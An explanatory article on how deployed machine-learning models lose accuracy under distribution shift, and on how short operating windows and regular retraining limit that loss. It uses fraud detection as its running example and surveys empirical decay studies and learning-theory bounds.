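# Short deployment windows and regular retraining as a defence against distribution shift

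## How deployed models fall out of date, and what a short operating window is meant to do

An algorithm trains a machine-learning model by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until the model's outputs fit past data. Developers usually then fix the weights and release the model, so it stays the same while the world changes. One common remedy is to run each version only briefly, then replace it with one retrained on recent data. Card-payment companies have done this for years. The idea also appears in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend, where the hope is that frequent retraining corrects small errors before they add up to large ones.

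Suppose a card company trains a fraud detector at the end of January and is still running it, unchanged, at the end of June. The detector estimates the probability that a payment is fraudulent from the amount, the time, the merchant and how the purchase compares with the cardholder's habits. Investigators look into the payments with the highest probabilities. Meanwhile, people start booking holidays, shops redesign their checkout pages, and fraudsters whose winter methods no longer work try others. Stripe's *How we built it*, an engineer's account of the payments company's fraud system, describes a similar shift in fraud over almost seven years, from mainly stolen cards to a mix that includes rapid "card testing", in which fraudsters push through many payments to find out which stolen numbers still work.

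The problem is that developers trained the detector once on a fixed dataset and expected future data to resemble it closely, not that anything in the detector has broken. In *Evolving Machine Learning in Non-Stationary Environments*, Cabrera Martin, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) find this assumption throughout the field.

### Kinds of shift, and their timing

Write X for the inputs (everything the detector receives about a payment) and Y for the correct output (fraud or genuine). The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the frequency of each combination. Distribution shift is a difference between the joint distribution behind the training data and the one the model meets in use. It comes in several kinds because the joint distribution factors in two ways,

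P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X) = P(Y) · P(X | Y),

where P(Y | X) is the probability of each output given the input, and one factor can move while its partner stays put.

In *covariate shift*, P(X) changes but P(Y | X) does not. Cardholders travel in June, so the detector receives far more foreign hotel bookings than in January, but each booking is as likely to be fraudulent as before. Whether this harms the detector's predictions depends on how well the January data covered the new inputs. If it held plenty of foreign bookings, the detector's probabilities for them are probably still good; if it held only a handful, the June probabilities may be little better than guesses. Dasari (2026), in *When to Retrain*, found a harmless case in a public fraud dataset of 590,000 transactions. By a strict statistical test, 190 of the 428 inputs had shifted between the first half of the data and the second,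 but accuracy did not consistently fall.

*Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) defines *label shift* as a change in P(Y) while P(X | Y) stays the same. Suppose thieves sell a large batch of card numbers and fraud rises from 1 payment in 1,000 (roughly Stripe's figure) to 3 in 1,000, while fraudulent payments look the same as before. The odds of fraud then triple for every payment, so a payment that the detector scores at 5 percent (odds of 1 to 19) should now score about 14 percent (3 to 19). The detector still ranks payments in the right order, but its probabilities are too low, and a rule such as "block anything above 10 percent" lets through payments it should stop.

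*Concept drift* is a change over time in P(Y | X), so that the correct output for the same input changes. For example, a burst of one-dollar donations to a charity might nearly always be genuine in January but nearly always fraudulent by June, after card testers have discovered the donation page. A fraud detector could not learn this change from January data, however much of it there was.

These kinds of shift overlap, since label shift also changes P(Y | X), as in the step from 5 to 14 percent. *Drift Happens* (Holzinger and Colletti, 2026) notes that they rarely occur in isolation. The terms are also used loosely, and the standard review, *Learning under Concept Drift* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2020), applies "concept drift" to any change in the joint distribution. The narrower sense is more useful for thinking about retraining because it identifies the changes that make old examples misleading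 rather than merely unrepresentative.

Distribution shift can be abrupt, gradual or recurring, and all three occur in fraud detection. In *Machine Learning for Fraud Detection in E-Commerce* (2021), Tax, de Vries and colleagues, who work on fraud at Booking.com, attribute many abrupt shifts to the company's own software releases. A new registration page, for example, changes the data as soon as it goes live. Fraudsters tend to cause gradual shift, because they send more of the attacks that get through and fewer of those that fail. They also cause recurring shift by occasionally retrying old attacks to check whether the defences still catch them. Seasonal changes in honest customers' behaviour cause recurring shift too. *Learner-based Concept Drift Detection* (2026) distinguishes a fourth pattern, incremental drift, in which the old concept passes slowly through intermediate stages, though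 some researchers count this as a type of gradual drift.

Frequent retraining suits gradual shift best. After an abrupt change, even a model trained the day before is immediately out of date, and a short window only shortens the wait for a retrained one. When shift is recurring, recent data can be less useful than older data. For example, a detector trained on payments from October and November may do worse in December than one trained on payments from the previous December.

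### The retraining cycle

The *operating window* is the period for which one version of a model may run before its operators replace, retrain or reset it. A short window is meant to leave little time for conditions to diverge from the data used to train the current version. To keep the window short, a team has to repeat a cycle of seven steps: collect data, label them, train, check, release, run and replace.

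Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, in *Credit Card Fraud Detection*, describe most of this cycle in a real system, modelled on the one their industrial partner uses every day. The company collects each authorised payment in a database and adds computed inputs such as the cardholder's average spending. Investigators telephone cardholders about the most suspicious payments and mark each one genuine or fraudulent, but they can check only a few alerts a day. For the remaining payments, the company waits to see whether cardholders dispute them. It treats any payment that nobody disputes within a set period, such as a month, as genuine.

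Every evening, once enough of the investigators' answers have come in, the company trains a new classifier on the labels available so far. That classifier scores all of the next day's payments. It is a *frozen model*, meaning that its weights do not change between releases. (Some teams instead use *incremental updating*, making small weight changes after each new example or batch.)

A retrained version must pass a set of tests, called the *release check*, before it replaces the old one. *ChequeMark* (2026), a design for catching fraudulent business deposits at a bank, describes such a procedure, though its retraining part is not yet in use. The bank would retrain on twelve months of labelled data, test the new version on data held back from training, and record every version in a register as shadow, production or retired. A shadow version scores live cases while the production version still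 makes the decisions, so staff can compare the two at no risk to customers. Large payment processors do this as standard practice, according to *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026).

Retraining can start on a fixed schedule or when a *drift alarm*, a statistical test on inputs or errors, detects a change.

### Four lengths of time

People who discuss retraining "often" or on "recent" data tend to conflate four lengths of time that a team can set, or at least influence, separately. The last column of the table gives invented but plausible values for the fraud detector.

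| Length | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Training window | The stretch of past data on which the team trains a version | 90 days |
| Retraining interval | The time from the start of one retraining to the start of the next | 7 days |
| Retraining latency | The delay between deciding to retrain and having the new version in service | 3 days |
| Operating window | The period for which one version may run | 7 days |

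With a label delay of 30 days, a retraining that begins on 1 June uses payments from 2 February to 2 May, because later payments do not yet have complete labels. Training, checking and release take until 4 June. The previous version, in service since 28 May, scores payments until the new one replaces it that day. The team begins the next retraining on 8 June and replaces the 4 June version on 11 June.

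On its last day, that version is scoring payments 40 days newer than the newest fully labelled payment it learned from: 30 days of label delay, 3 of latency and 7 of operation. For the detector trained on 31 January and still running on 30 June, the same gap is 180 days, so the weekly schedule removes most of the staleness. Cutting the operating window further, to a single day, would reduce the gap only from 40 days to 34, because the other 33 days come from labelling and latency. *Model age*, the time since a model was last trained on data that was then current, leaves out the label delay, so by that measure the version is only ten days old on 11 June.

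The wait for reliable labels can limit how quickly a model is retrained more than computing time does. Stripe cut the training time for its fraud model to under two hours, but investigators and cardholders still need days or weeks to settle which payments were fraudulent.

The training window and the operating window are easily confused because both are called "the window". *Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (2026) describes an experiment in which the loan model for 2015 learns from loans issued in 2012 to 2014, so the training window is three years and the operating window is one. This set-up makes the strategy look slightly better than it would in practice. In January 2015 a lender would know the outcome of very few loans issued the month before, so a real schedule needs a gap between the two windows. The Fraud Detection Handbook's *Validation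 strategies* includes such a gap. It trains a model on one week of payments, skips the next week while labels arrive, and uses the model in the third week. It also discards older payments because of concept drift.

The operating window and the retraining interval are equal as long as each new version is released on schedule. If the version due on 11 June fails its release check, the retraining interval is still seven days, but the version from 4 June now runs for fourteen. A team that treats its operating window as a hard limit therefore needs a fallback, such as hand-written rules or manual review.

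Retraining latency limits how short the interval between retrainings can be. In Dasari's simulations, no retraining could start while another was under way. With a latency of 520 time steps and a planned interval of 500, the system skipped every other retraining and carried out only about 10 of the 20 it was allowed. A team with spare computers could avoid the skips by running several retrainings in parallel, but each version would still enter service after the same delay.

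### What the strategy takes for granted

A short operating window does its job only under conditions that have little to do with the schedule itself.

1. *The shift within one window is small.* A frozen model cannot adapt to a change that comes the day after release, and its errors last until the next version is ready.

2. *Fresh, correctly labelled data arrive in time.* Labels for card fraud take days or weeks. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* puts the delay at months to years for insurance claims and at years for some clinical outcomes, so a hospital could retrain every night and still have no long-term results for this year's patients. Late labels hide the problem as well as delaying the cure: until they arrive, Tax and colleagues point out, a team can detect concept drift only if the inputs happen to change along with it.

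3. *Retraining succeeds.* The new version has to be better than the old one on the data it will meet, and good enough in absolute terms. In *Does Explainability Survive Data Drift?* (2026), retrained fraud detectors beat one left alone since its first training but still lost accuracy from period to period.

4. *People can repair the mistakes made within a window.* A bank can refund a stolen payment. Where a single error does permanent harm, a better version next week comes too late.

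5. *The model does not corrupt its own training data.* Fraud detection breaks this condition from the start. When the system blocks a payment, nobody finds out for certain whether it was fraud, so the payment never gets a reliable label, and the next version learns mainly from what the last one let through. A company can approve a random share of payments regardless of their scores, which yields unbiased labels at the price of letting some fraud succeed. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) draws the line between this problem and ordinary lateness. If neither the model's decision nor the true answer affects which labels arrive or when, an accuracy estimate based on them is merely out of date. If either does, the estimate can be biased, and waiting longer need not put it right.

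## How quickly models lose accuracy after training

The faster a model loses accuracy, the shorter its deployment window needs to be. Researchers have measured this rate for models that predict wind, star ratings and the lifetimes of computing jobs, among other things. Some need replacing within hours, while others lose almost no accuracy in a year.

### Drift matrices and decay curves

The usual way to measure decay is to replay history. Researchers cut a dated dataset into periods, train one version on the data up to the end of each period, and test every version on every period. The scores fill a *temporal drift matrix*, which Holzinger and Colletti define as

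M_ij = perf(f_i, D_j),

where f_i is the version trained on all data up to and including period i, D_j is the test data from period j, and perf is a score such as accuracy. Here is a small matrix for the fraud detector, with invented figures for the percentage of frauds it catches.

| | Tested on January | Tested on February | Tested on March |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to end of January | 95 | 92 | 85 |
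| Trained to end of February | 94 | 94 | 90 |
| Trained to end of March | 93 | 94 | 96 |

On the diagonal, each version meets payments from the last month of its training data (though not the same payments, since the testers hold some back). To the right of the diagonal it meets the future. Averaging the cells with the same gap between training and test gives the *decay curve*,

F(ℓ) = mean over i of M_i,i+ℓ,

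where ℓ is the gap in periods. In this example the curve falls from 95 at a gap of zero to 91 after one month and 85 after two. Holzinger and Colletti also use a single figure, the average of the diagonal minus the average of all the future cells, which here is 95 − 89 = 6 points.

Both measures can mislead, because some periods are harder than others. If fraud is unusually well disguised in March, every version does badly that month, however recently it was trained. *Time Waits for No One! Analysis and Challenges of Temporal Misalignment* (Luu, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by testing versions trained on different periods against the same test period. The far end of the curve is also based on very few cells. In the example, the two-month value comes from a single cell, for the version with the least training data, so a steep drop there may have little to do with age.

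### Portraits, reviews and abstracts

Holzinger and Colletti filled such matrices for three datasets. The first contains 37,921 portraits of American high-school seniors from 1905 to 2013, which the models classify by sex. The second contains 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, for which the models predict the star rating. The third contains abstracts of scientific preprints from 2000 to 2025, which the models assign to subjects. Holzinger and Colletti used about twenty models for each task. Some were networks trained on the dataset itself. Others were pretrained encoders, which are large networks already trained on broad collections of images or text, with only a small final layer trained for the task.

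| Task and score | Model | Diagonal average | Future average | Decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portraits, accuracy | Large convolutional network | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 points |
| Portraits, accuracy | Small plain network | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 points |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | Recurrent network | 0.696 | 0.824 | 0.128 |
| Reviews, squared error (lower is better) | Network that ignores word order | 0.766 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
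| Abstracts, ranking score | Recurrent network | 98.1% | 95.2% | 2.9 points |
| Abstracts, ranking score | Network that ignores word order | 97.3% | 93.9% | 3.4 points |

On the portraits and the reviews, the models that were most accurate at first tended to lose accuracy fastest. Holzinger and Colletti's explanation is that the features that improve accuracy most at training time are also the most specific to that time. A convolutional network detects small local patterns wherever they appear in an image, so it can learn details that separate the sexes sharply in one period but stop doing so as hairstyles, clothing and photography change. A plain network, which treats the image as a list of pixel values, never learns those details, so it loses less accuracy when they change. The results on the abstracts are also consistent with this explanation. All the models there used pretrained text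 representations that already captured a paper's topic, so no design was much more accurate than the others at first, and most lost about 3 points.

This pattern across model families does not demonstrate a mechanism. The families differ in size as well as design, and on the portraits the smallest convolutional and plain networks lost less accuracy than larger networks of the same type.

A model that loses accuracy quickly can still be a good choice. The large convolutional network lost almost twice as many points as the small plain one, yet it had the highest average accuracy on future portraits of all 21 models. The steep later loss hardly matters to a team that retrains often, because the team replaces each version before that loss occurs. The steadier model becomes attractive when the team expects to leave it running for a long time.

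Losses also varied widely by training date, which the averages don't show. Pretrained encoders lost only 7.9 to 10.4 points on the portraits overall, but the versions trained through 1944 lost 21.4 points on average, more than any other family. The overall losses are probably small partly because early versions scored close to 50 percent, the level of guessing, and so had almost no accuracy to lose. Convolutional networks trained through 1978 did 5.3 points better on later years than on 1978 itself. The later portraits must have been easier to classify, since the models did not change after training.

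### Wind, computing jobs and malware

*Hybrid Edge-HPC Systems for Low-Latency Data-Driven Inference* (Kurafeeva, Hartung and colleagues, 2026) describes farming models that go out of date within hours. The models predict airflow inside a screenhouse, a large netted enclosure that protects citrus trees from a disease-carrying insect. Growers use the predictions to plan spraying, irrigation and frost protection. Simulating the airflow directly takes too long to be useful on the farm, so a computing cluster runs 72 simulations based on recent sensor readings, trains a small model to imitate them, and sends the model to an inexpensive computer on site. The model is most accurate for the conditions used in those simulations, and its error grows as the weather changes.

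A new model takes 134.8 minutes to produce on average, including about 52 minutes of simulation, 14 of data conversion and 55 of training. Its newest data are therefore more than two hours old when it is deployed and, if the next model takes just as long, about four and a half hours old when it is replaced. Running extra jobs on a shared supercomputer cut the average interval between models to 50 minutes, but the team typically waited about 17 hours for each new allocation of computing time.

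The sensors limit what faster retraining could achieve. They deliver new readings every five minutes, so retraining more often than that would add no information. They also measure wind speed with an error of at least 0.44 metres per second, so nobody could tell whether a model's error had fallen below that level.

*LAVA* (Ling, Worah and colleagues, 2024) describes a model used in Google's data centres that can go much longer without retraining. It predicts how long each virtual machine (a rented share of a physical server) will keep running, so that the scheduler can pack machines together efficiently. The model stays accurate for several months, but keeping its accuracy high requires retraining about once a month, because new kinds of work arrive and existing customers change their habits. Google could release a new version every week with the scheduler's regular software updates, but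 has little reason to because a month-old model is still accurate enough.

Malware detectors, like fraud detectors, face opponents who adapt to them. Bošanský, Hospodková and colleagues (2024) point out in *Counteracting Concept Drift by Learning with Future Malware Predictions* that attackers can often test a malicious file against the current detector and alter it until it passes. The shift then depends on which detector is in use, so the rate at which one detector loses accuracy may not apply to its replacement. Spam filters have the same problem, and in an earlier study that Bošanský and colleagues cite, a simple spam filter's accuracy fell from 97 to 75 percent over four years.

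One malware experiment compares a regularly retrained detector with one that also trains on some files from the test period. No company could build the second detector, because it would need files from the future, but it helps to interpret the results. If both detectors do badly in some month, that month's files were hard to classify, but if only the regularly retrained one does, its training data were out of date.

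### Language models

Language models are already months out of date when they are released. *LLMLagBench*, a 2025 benchmark of training cutoffs, lists Claude 3 Opus as released in March 2024 with training data up to August 2023, and Claude Sonnet 4 as released in May 2025 with data up to January 2025. Any ageing during deployment adds to these gaps of about seven and four months.

To measure decay in isolation, Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small language model on each year of web text in three large collections, the longest running from 2013 to 2025. They then tested the models on text from other years. If L(s,t) is the prediction error on text from year t of a model trained on year s, their measure is the excess error

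ΔL(s,t) = L(s,t) − L(t,t).

Subtracting the error of a model trained on the test year removes the effect of some years being harder than others. The remaining error grew smoothly with the number of years between training and test. It grew faster when the test text was written after the training text than when it was written before, so a developer who tests a model on older documents will underestimate how quickly it will lose accuracy in use.

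Some of this shift came from how the text was collected. Common Crawl, the web archive behind all three collections, widened its coverage in 2017, and the number of distinct websites in them doubled or tripled.

How much age matters also depends on the subject. In *TiC-LM*, Li, Armandpour and colleagues (2025) trained models on 114 snapshots of Common Crawl from 2013 to 2024, introduced one at a time, and tested them on web pages and specialised material. Mixing older pages into the training data hurt performance on the programming site Stack Overflow and on documentation for PyTorch, a fast-changing software library. It helped with mathematics and with NumPy, a more stable library.

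*LibEvoBench* (2026) finds the same split within programming. Coding models scored about equally well on old and new releases of a library when tested on functions that had not changed. On functions that had changed, their scores fell 4.8 points across releases from before their training cutoff and a further 8.3 points on releases after it. The early losses probably occurred because programmers had written little code with the newest releases when the developers gathered the training data. A model's knowledge therefore becomes sparser before its official cutoff, so counting its age from that date understates how outdated it is.

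Making models larger does not stop them from losing accuracy. In *LibEvoBench*, three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model, all trained on the same data, had almost identical decay curves, though the more capable ones started higher. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026), a project on historical Polish, cites a 2021 study that also found that scale alone does not fix the decay.

Whether decay shows up can depend on how researchers write the questions. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two sets of questions based on the same kind of scientific papers. Most models did visibly worse on papers published after their cutoff when the questions were fill-in-the-blank and taken directly from the text. There was no such drop on multi-step questions that a language model had written from the papers, so worse recall need not mean worse reasoning. The proposed explanation is that rewriting disguises the source, so a model gains little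 from having seen the paper in training.

The same caution applies to an older result on forecasting. In *Is Your LLM Outdated?*, Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024) asked language models about real events, such as a president's approval rating on a given date. The November 2023 version of GPT-4 answered 66 percent of questions correctly about events before its release, but only 45 percent about events in the first two months after it. Over the next eight months, its score moved between 36 and 47 percent with no steady decline. The sudden drop and later plateau suggest that the model lost accuracy because it had to predict answers instead of recalling them, more than because its knowledge was gradually ageing.

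Luu and colleagues measured slower changes in text over several years. They trained GPT-2, an early language model, for eight tasks and calculated how much its performance fell, on average, for each year separating the training and test data. When predicting a politician's party from a tweet, the model lost 7.72 points a year on the F1 score, a 0-to-100 measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. Part of this loss came from label shift, as Republican tweets outnumbered Democratic ones by two to one in 2015 and the ratio had reversed by 2020. When predicting the star rating of a Yelp review, the model lost only 0.26 points a year, too little to distinguish clearly from noise.

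A team could estimate a deployment window from these rates by dividing the loss it can tolerate by the loss per year. With a tolerance of one point, the tweet classifier could run for about 47 days and the review classifier for nearly four years. Late labels and the time needed to retrain would use up part of those 47 days before the model entered service.

### When accuracy drops suddenly

That calculation assumes that accuracy falls at a steady rate, and Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, found that it often does not. They paired four common types of model with 32 datasets on weather, hospital waiting times, flight delays and share prices, which made 128 combinations. For each one they simulated 20,000 deployments. Every simulation picked a random release date, trained a model on the year before it, and tested the model at a random later age.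 The measure was relative error,

E_rel(a) = MSE(t₀ + a) / MSE(t₀),

where MSE is the mean squared error, t₀ the release date and a the model's age. A value of 2 means that the error has doubled since training.

Models degraded in 91 percent of the combinations of model and dataset, even though Vela and colleagues had chosen datasets without abrupt changes in the quantity to predict, and models that performed well at the start. Some models got worse gradually, while others worked well for a long time and then failed abruptly. In one case, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year before its error rose sharply, but a linear model trained and tested on the same data remained accurate throughout.

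Vela and colleagues conclude that shifts in the data cannot fully explain this ageing. They are right in that the same shift can ruin one model and leave another unharmed. But a frozen model always gives the same output for the same input, so its expected error can change only if the joint distribution of inputs and correct outputs does. The supposedly steady data must therefore have changed in some way. A slow trend, for example, may have carried the inputs beyond the range of the training data, where the linear model's straight line still fit and the neural network's more flexible curve did not.

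A replay of historical data can support an operating window only as long as the model ages it covers, because extrapolating beyond them is risky. A team might test a model up to an age of six months, find that its error has risen by 3 percent, and conclude that it would rise by about 12 percent over two years. The neural network in the study would have passed that test easily and failed long before two years. The replay also has to use the model the team intends to release, since a good result for a linear model is weak evidence that a neural network will do well on the same data.

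The median error can also stay low while individual models become unreliable. This happened in some combinations, where the gap between the better and worse deployments widened. Some errors rose and fell over the year, even where the data showed no obvious seasons, so a three-month test could easily fall between two peaks and miss them.

A safer method is to choose the window using the chance of failure at each model age. Vela and colleagues calculate the probability that a model's relative error is still below 2. A team could choose the longest window throughout which that probability stays above, say, 95 percent. Some models may have no such window, because the probability was not always high even shortly after training.

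## Why a short window limits error, and how much past data to train on

Replaying old data shows how the performance of particular models changed over one period. To get guarantees that hold for any model, learning theorists assume a limit on how fast the joint distribution can change. That assumption gives a simple bound on how much worse a frozen model can get during its operating window. It also shows why frequent retraining has limited value, because there are never many recent examples to learn from when the distribution keeps changing.

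### How much a frozen model can lose

The usual measure of distance between two distributions P and Q is *total variation*,

TV(P, Q) = max over A of |P(A) − Q(A)|,

where A ranges over all events. If fraudulent payments from new accounts make up 1 percent of payments in January and 3 percent in June, the total variation between the two months is at least 0.02. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no outcomes in common.

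Suppose that the loss on each case lies between 0 and 1 (say, 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one), and that the distribution moves by at most Δ in total variation at each step. Write L_t(f) for the expected loss of model f at step t. A model frozen at step 0 then satisfies

L_h(f) ≤ L_0(f) + hΔ.

After h moves of at most Δ each, the distribution is at most hΔ from where it began. The cases that f gets wrong form an event, so their probability changes by at most hΔ. If the loss can also take values between 0 and 1, its expectation is the average, over thresholds u from 0 to 1, of the probability that the loss exceeds u. Each of those probabilities changes by at most hΔ, so the expectation does too.

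For the fraud detector, let Δ be 0.001 a day, an invented figure. The detector left alone since January has a gap of 180 days between its newest labelled payment and its last day of use, so its error rate could have risen by up to 18 percentage points over that time. Weekly replacement shortens the gap to 40 days, which limits the rise to 4 points, and daily replacement shortens it to 34 days, which limits the rise to 3.4.

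The true loss is often much smaller, because total variation counts every change in the data, including changes that don't affect the model's error. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, give an extreme example. Data points are first spread evenly over a tall rectangle, then over another of the same width that extends as far down as the first extended up. The two rectangles overlap only in the middle, so the total variation approaches 1 as they get taller. But if the correct label and the predictions of all the models under consideration depend only on horizontal position, no model's error changes.

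Mohri and Muñoz Medina therefore use the *discrepancy*, the largest change in expected loss for any model in the class F that the team might choose from:

disc(P, Q) = max over f in F of |L_P(f) − L_Q(f)|.

The hΔ bound still holds if Δ limits the discrepancy per step. For losses between 0 and 1, the discrepancy never exceeds the total variation, so the new bound is at least as tight, and sometimes much tighter.

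### Why recent data run short

The hΔ bound compares a model's later loss with its loss at the start, which may already be high. A team that trains only on yesterday's payments has a very fresh model that has learned from very few frauds. Mazzetto and Upfal (2023), in *An Adaptive Algorithm for Learning with Unknown Distribution Drift*, split the resulting error into two parts. *Statistical error* comes from having too few examples and shrinks as the training window grows. *Drift error* comes from examples that no longer represent the present, and it can grow with the window. For a model trained on the latest n examples, the sum is of order

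√(d/n) + nΔ,

where Δ is now the limit on movement per example. The sum bounds the excess error, meaning the error beyond that of the best model in the class on today's data. The complexity of the class is d, its *VC dimension*: the largest number of points that its models can label in every possible way. For straight lines that divide a plane in two, d is 3.

Setting the derivative with respect to n to zero gives the best training window,

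n = (d / 4Δ²)^(1/3),

and putting this back into the sum gives an error of about 1.9 (dΔ)^(1/3). The table shows the trade-off for d = 100 and Δ = 10⁻⁶, leaving out the constant factors in the theorems.

| Training examples | Statistical error | Drift error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.316 | 0.001 | 0.317 |
| 10,000 | 0.100 | 0.010 | 0.110 |
| 29,240 (best) | 0.058 | 0.029 | 0.088 |
| 100,000 | 0.032 | 0.100 | 0.132 |
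| 1,000,000 | 0.010 | 1.000 | 1.010 |

If the card company gets 1,000 labelled payments a day, a Δ of 10⁻⁶ per payment equals 0.001 a day, and the best training window is about 29 days. The company must then add the drift between its newest labelled payment and the payment it is scoring. This drift does not depend on n, so it does not change the best training window. The total is 0.088 + 0.040 = 0.128 with weekly replacement and 0.088 + 0.034 = 0.122 with daily replacement. Even if labels arrived instantly and retraining were instant and free, retraining more often could not reduce the 0.088, because it comes from the shortage of examples that are still relevant.

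With eight times as many labels per day, the distribution would move only an eighth as far between consecutive examples, which would halve the bound to 0.044. The best training window would then hold about 117,000 payments but cover only 15 days. Using a simpler model class to cut d to an eighth would also halve the bound, but the best model in that class may be worse to begin with.

These figures show how the quantities depend on one another, but they do not predict a real system's error. Large neural networks can have an enormous VC dimension, and at d = 1,000,000 the same formula gives 1.9, even though an error rate cannot exceed 1.

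The trade-off appears in practice. *Drift-Aware Variational Autoencoder-based Anomaly Detection with Two-level Ensembling* (2026) compares training windows of 100 to 2,000 examples for a model that detects anomalies. Before the data shifted, window size made little difference, mainly because the model was pretrained. After the shift, the model with a window of 2,000 adapted more slowly than the one with a window of 100, but ended up more accurate. A window of 1,000 gave the second-best final performance, clearly below that of 2,000, but the model adapted considerably sooner. The final design combines models with windows of 1,000 to 3,000 examples.

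### Where the cube root comes from

In *Tracking Drifting Concepts By Minimizing Disagreements*, Helmbold and Long (1994) use the story of Rip van Winkle's twenty-year sleep to ask how long someone can nap before losing touch with the world. In their model, the input distribution stays fixed and only the correct labels change, so the shift is pure concept drift. An adversary chooses the whole sequence of labelling rules in advance, but consecutive rules can disagree on at most a fraction Δ of inputs.

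Their algorithm uses only the most recent examples and picks the rule that disagrees with the fewest of them. It keeps the error below ε as long as Δ is at most a constant times ε²/(d ln(1/ε)). They also prove that, for two common classes of rule, no algorithm can tolerate a Δ larger than a constant times ε²/d, however much computing power it has.

Solving this for the error gives roughly √(dΔ), which is 0.01 for the values in the table, compared with 0.046 for (dΔ)^(1/3). The lower figure applies only when some rule in the class always gives the correct label. Statistical error then shrinks like d/n, much faster than √(d/n), so a shorter training window is enough. Fraud labels are noisy, and payments with identical inputs can be fraudulent or genuine, so the cube root is the more realistic guide.

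Bartlett (1992), in *Learning with a Slowly Changing Distribution*, had already let the distribution of examples change, and measured the change by total variation. His upper bound on the error falls at first as examples accumulate, then levels off at a value that depends on d and the rate of change, Δ. Philip Long later proved that an error of order (dΔ)^(1/3) is achievable when inputs and labels shift together. Barve and Long (1996), in *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions*, proved a nearly matching limit, showing that an excess error of at most ε can be guaranteed only if Δ is at most of order ε³/d. No algorithm can therefore avoid the cube root unless it uses more specific information about how the data change.

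### Choosing the training window without knowing Δ

The formula for n needs a value for Δ, which a team rarely has. If its estimate is too high, it throws away useful data, and if it is too low, it trains on misleading data. Mazzetto and Upfal avoid estimating Δ by testing longer and longer windows:

1. Start with the single latest example, so r = 1.
2. Measure the discrepancy between the latest r examples and the latest 2r.
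3. If it is no more than four times the statistical error expected from r examples, double r and return to step 2.
4. Otherwise, or when the data run out, stop and train on the latest r examples.

Doubling the window from the last r examples to the last 2r divides the statistical error by √2 and raises the drift error by at most the discrepancy between the two windows, so doubling is safe when the discrepancy is small. If the discrepancy is too large to be due to chance, the distribution must have changed substantially within the last 2r examples, and any longer window would include data from distributions at least that different from the current one.

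For yes-or-no classification, step 2 amounts to finding the model that best fits the latest 2r examples after flipping the labels of the newer half. If nothing has changed between the halves, any model that is right on the older half will tend to be wrong on the flipped half, so no model fits well. A good fit therefore means that the halves differ.

With high probability, the doubling method's error is within a constant factor of the best that any window length could guarantee. It can also be lower than the error from a window based on a correct value of Δ. Suppose a team has ten million examples and allows for a Δ of 10⁻⁶, but the distribution has not changed. The formula still gives a window of 29,240 examples, with a statistical error of 0.058. The doubling method would normally extend the window to several million examples, where the statistical error is below 0.01.

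Mazzetto and Upfal also construct a case in which the distribution moves by exactly Δ at every step but keeps moving back, so no past distribution is more than Δ from the current one. The formula adds up all the steps, so it discards old data that are still useful. The doubling method keeps them because it compares the data directly.

The method's full guarantee requires finding the best-fitting model exactly, which is too hard for many classes of model, and an approximation weakens the guarantee. The proof also multiplies the statistical error by 21, so the guarantee is more useful as support for the method's logic than as a prediction of the actual error. *An Improved Algorithm for Learning Drifting Discrete Distributions* (2024) tightens the bound for the simpler task of estimating the probabilities of separate categories. It calculates the statistical error from the data instead of assuming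 the worst case.

Other researchers have used similar comparisons. *A Stability Principle for Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2023) keeps older data unless pooling them with new data does detectable harm. *Model Assessment and Selection under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Han, Huang and Wang, 2024) applies an adaptive window to test data. As in training, a team estimating a model's current error must choose how much old data to use, because recent test cases are few and old ones may no longer be representative.

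### Restarts and a budget for change

A limit on every single step is a strong assumption, since many systems change little for months and then a lot in a week. Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, limit the total change instead. In each of T periods, a decision-maker picks an action x_t, such as a price, and pays a cost f_t(x_t). The cost functions are convex, or bowl-shaped, so an algorithm that keeps going downhill will not get stuck in a false minimum. The decision-maker sees only a noisy estimate of the slope at the chosen action. The cost functions can change between periods as long as the changes stay within a *variation budget* V:

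sum over t of max over x of |f_t(x) − f_{t−1}(x)| ≤ V.

The measure of performance is *regret*, the total loss incurred minus the total loss from choosing the best action in every period. The AI researcher Paul Christiano also uses a regret bound in his argument for frequent retraining.

Besbes and colleagues take an ordinary online learning algorithm, which adjusts its action after each period, and restart it every b periods. They prove that

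regret ≤ (T/b) · G(b) + 2bV,

with T/b rounded up. G(b) is the most that the algorithm can lose, over b periods, to the best single action for those periods. Each restart incurs this cost again, because the algorithm has to learn afresh.

The term 2bV bounds the extra loss from treating a changing problem as fixed between restarts. If the losses change by a total of v between two restarts, the loss of the action that was best at the start can rise by at most v, while the loss of another action can fall by at most v. The first action is therefore never more than 2v worse than the best one available, which adds up to at most 2bv over b periods. Summing over all the intervals between restarts gives 2bV.

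For gradient descent, which takes a step downhill after each period, G(b) grows like √b. The best interval is then of order (T/V)^(2/3), and the regret is of order V^(1/3) T^(2/3). With a million periods and V = 1, and ignoring constants, the best interval is about 10,000 periods and the regret is about 0.01 per period. If V is 8, the best interval falls to 2,500 periods and the regret doubles. The cube root appears for the same reason as before. Dividing the bound by T gives 1/√b plus a multiple of b·V/T, which is the earlier trade-off with the average change per period, V/T, in place of Δ.

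No method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor. To prove this, Besbes and colleagues imagine an adversary who picks one of two almost flat cost functions at random, and always picks again before the decision-maker has seen enough noisy feedback to tell which one applies. If the budget grows in proportion to T, no method can make the average regret fall to zero.

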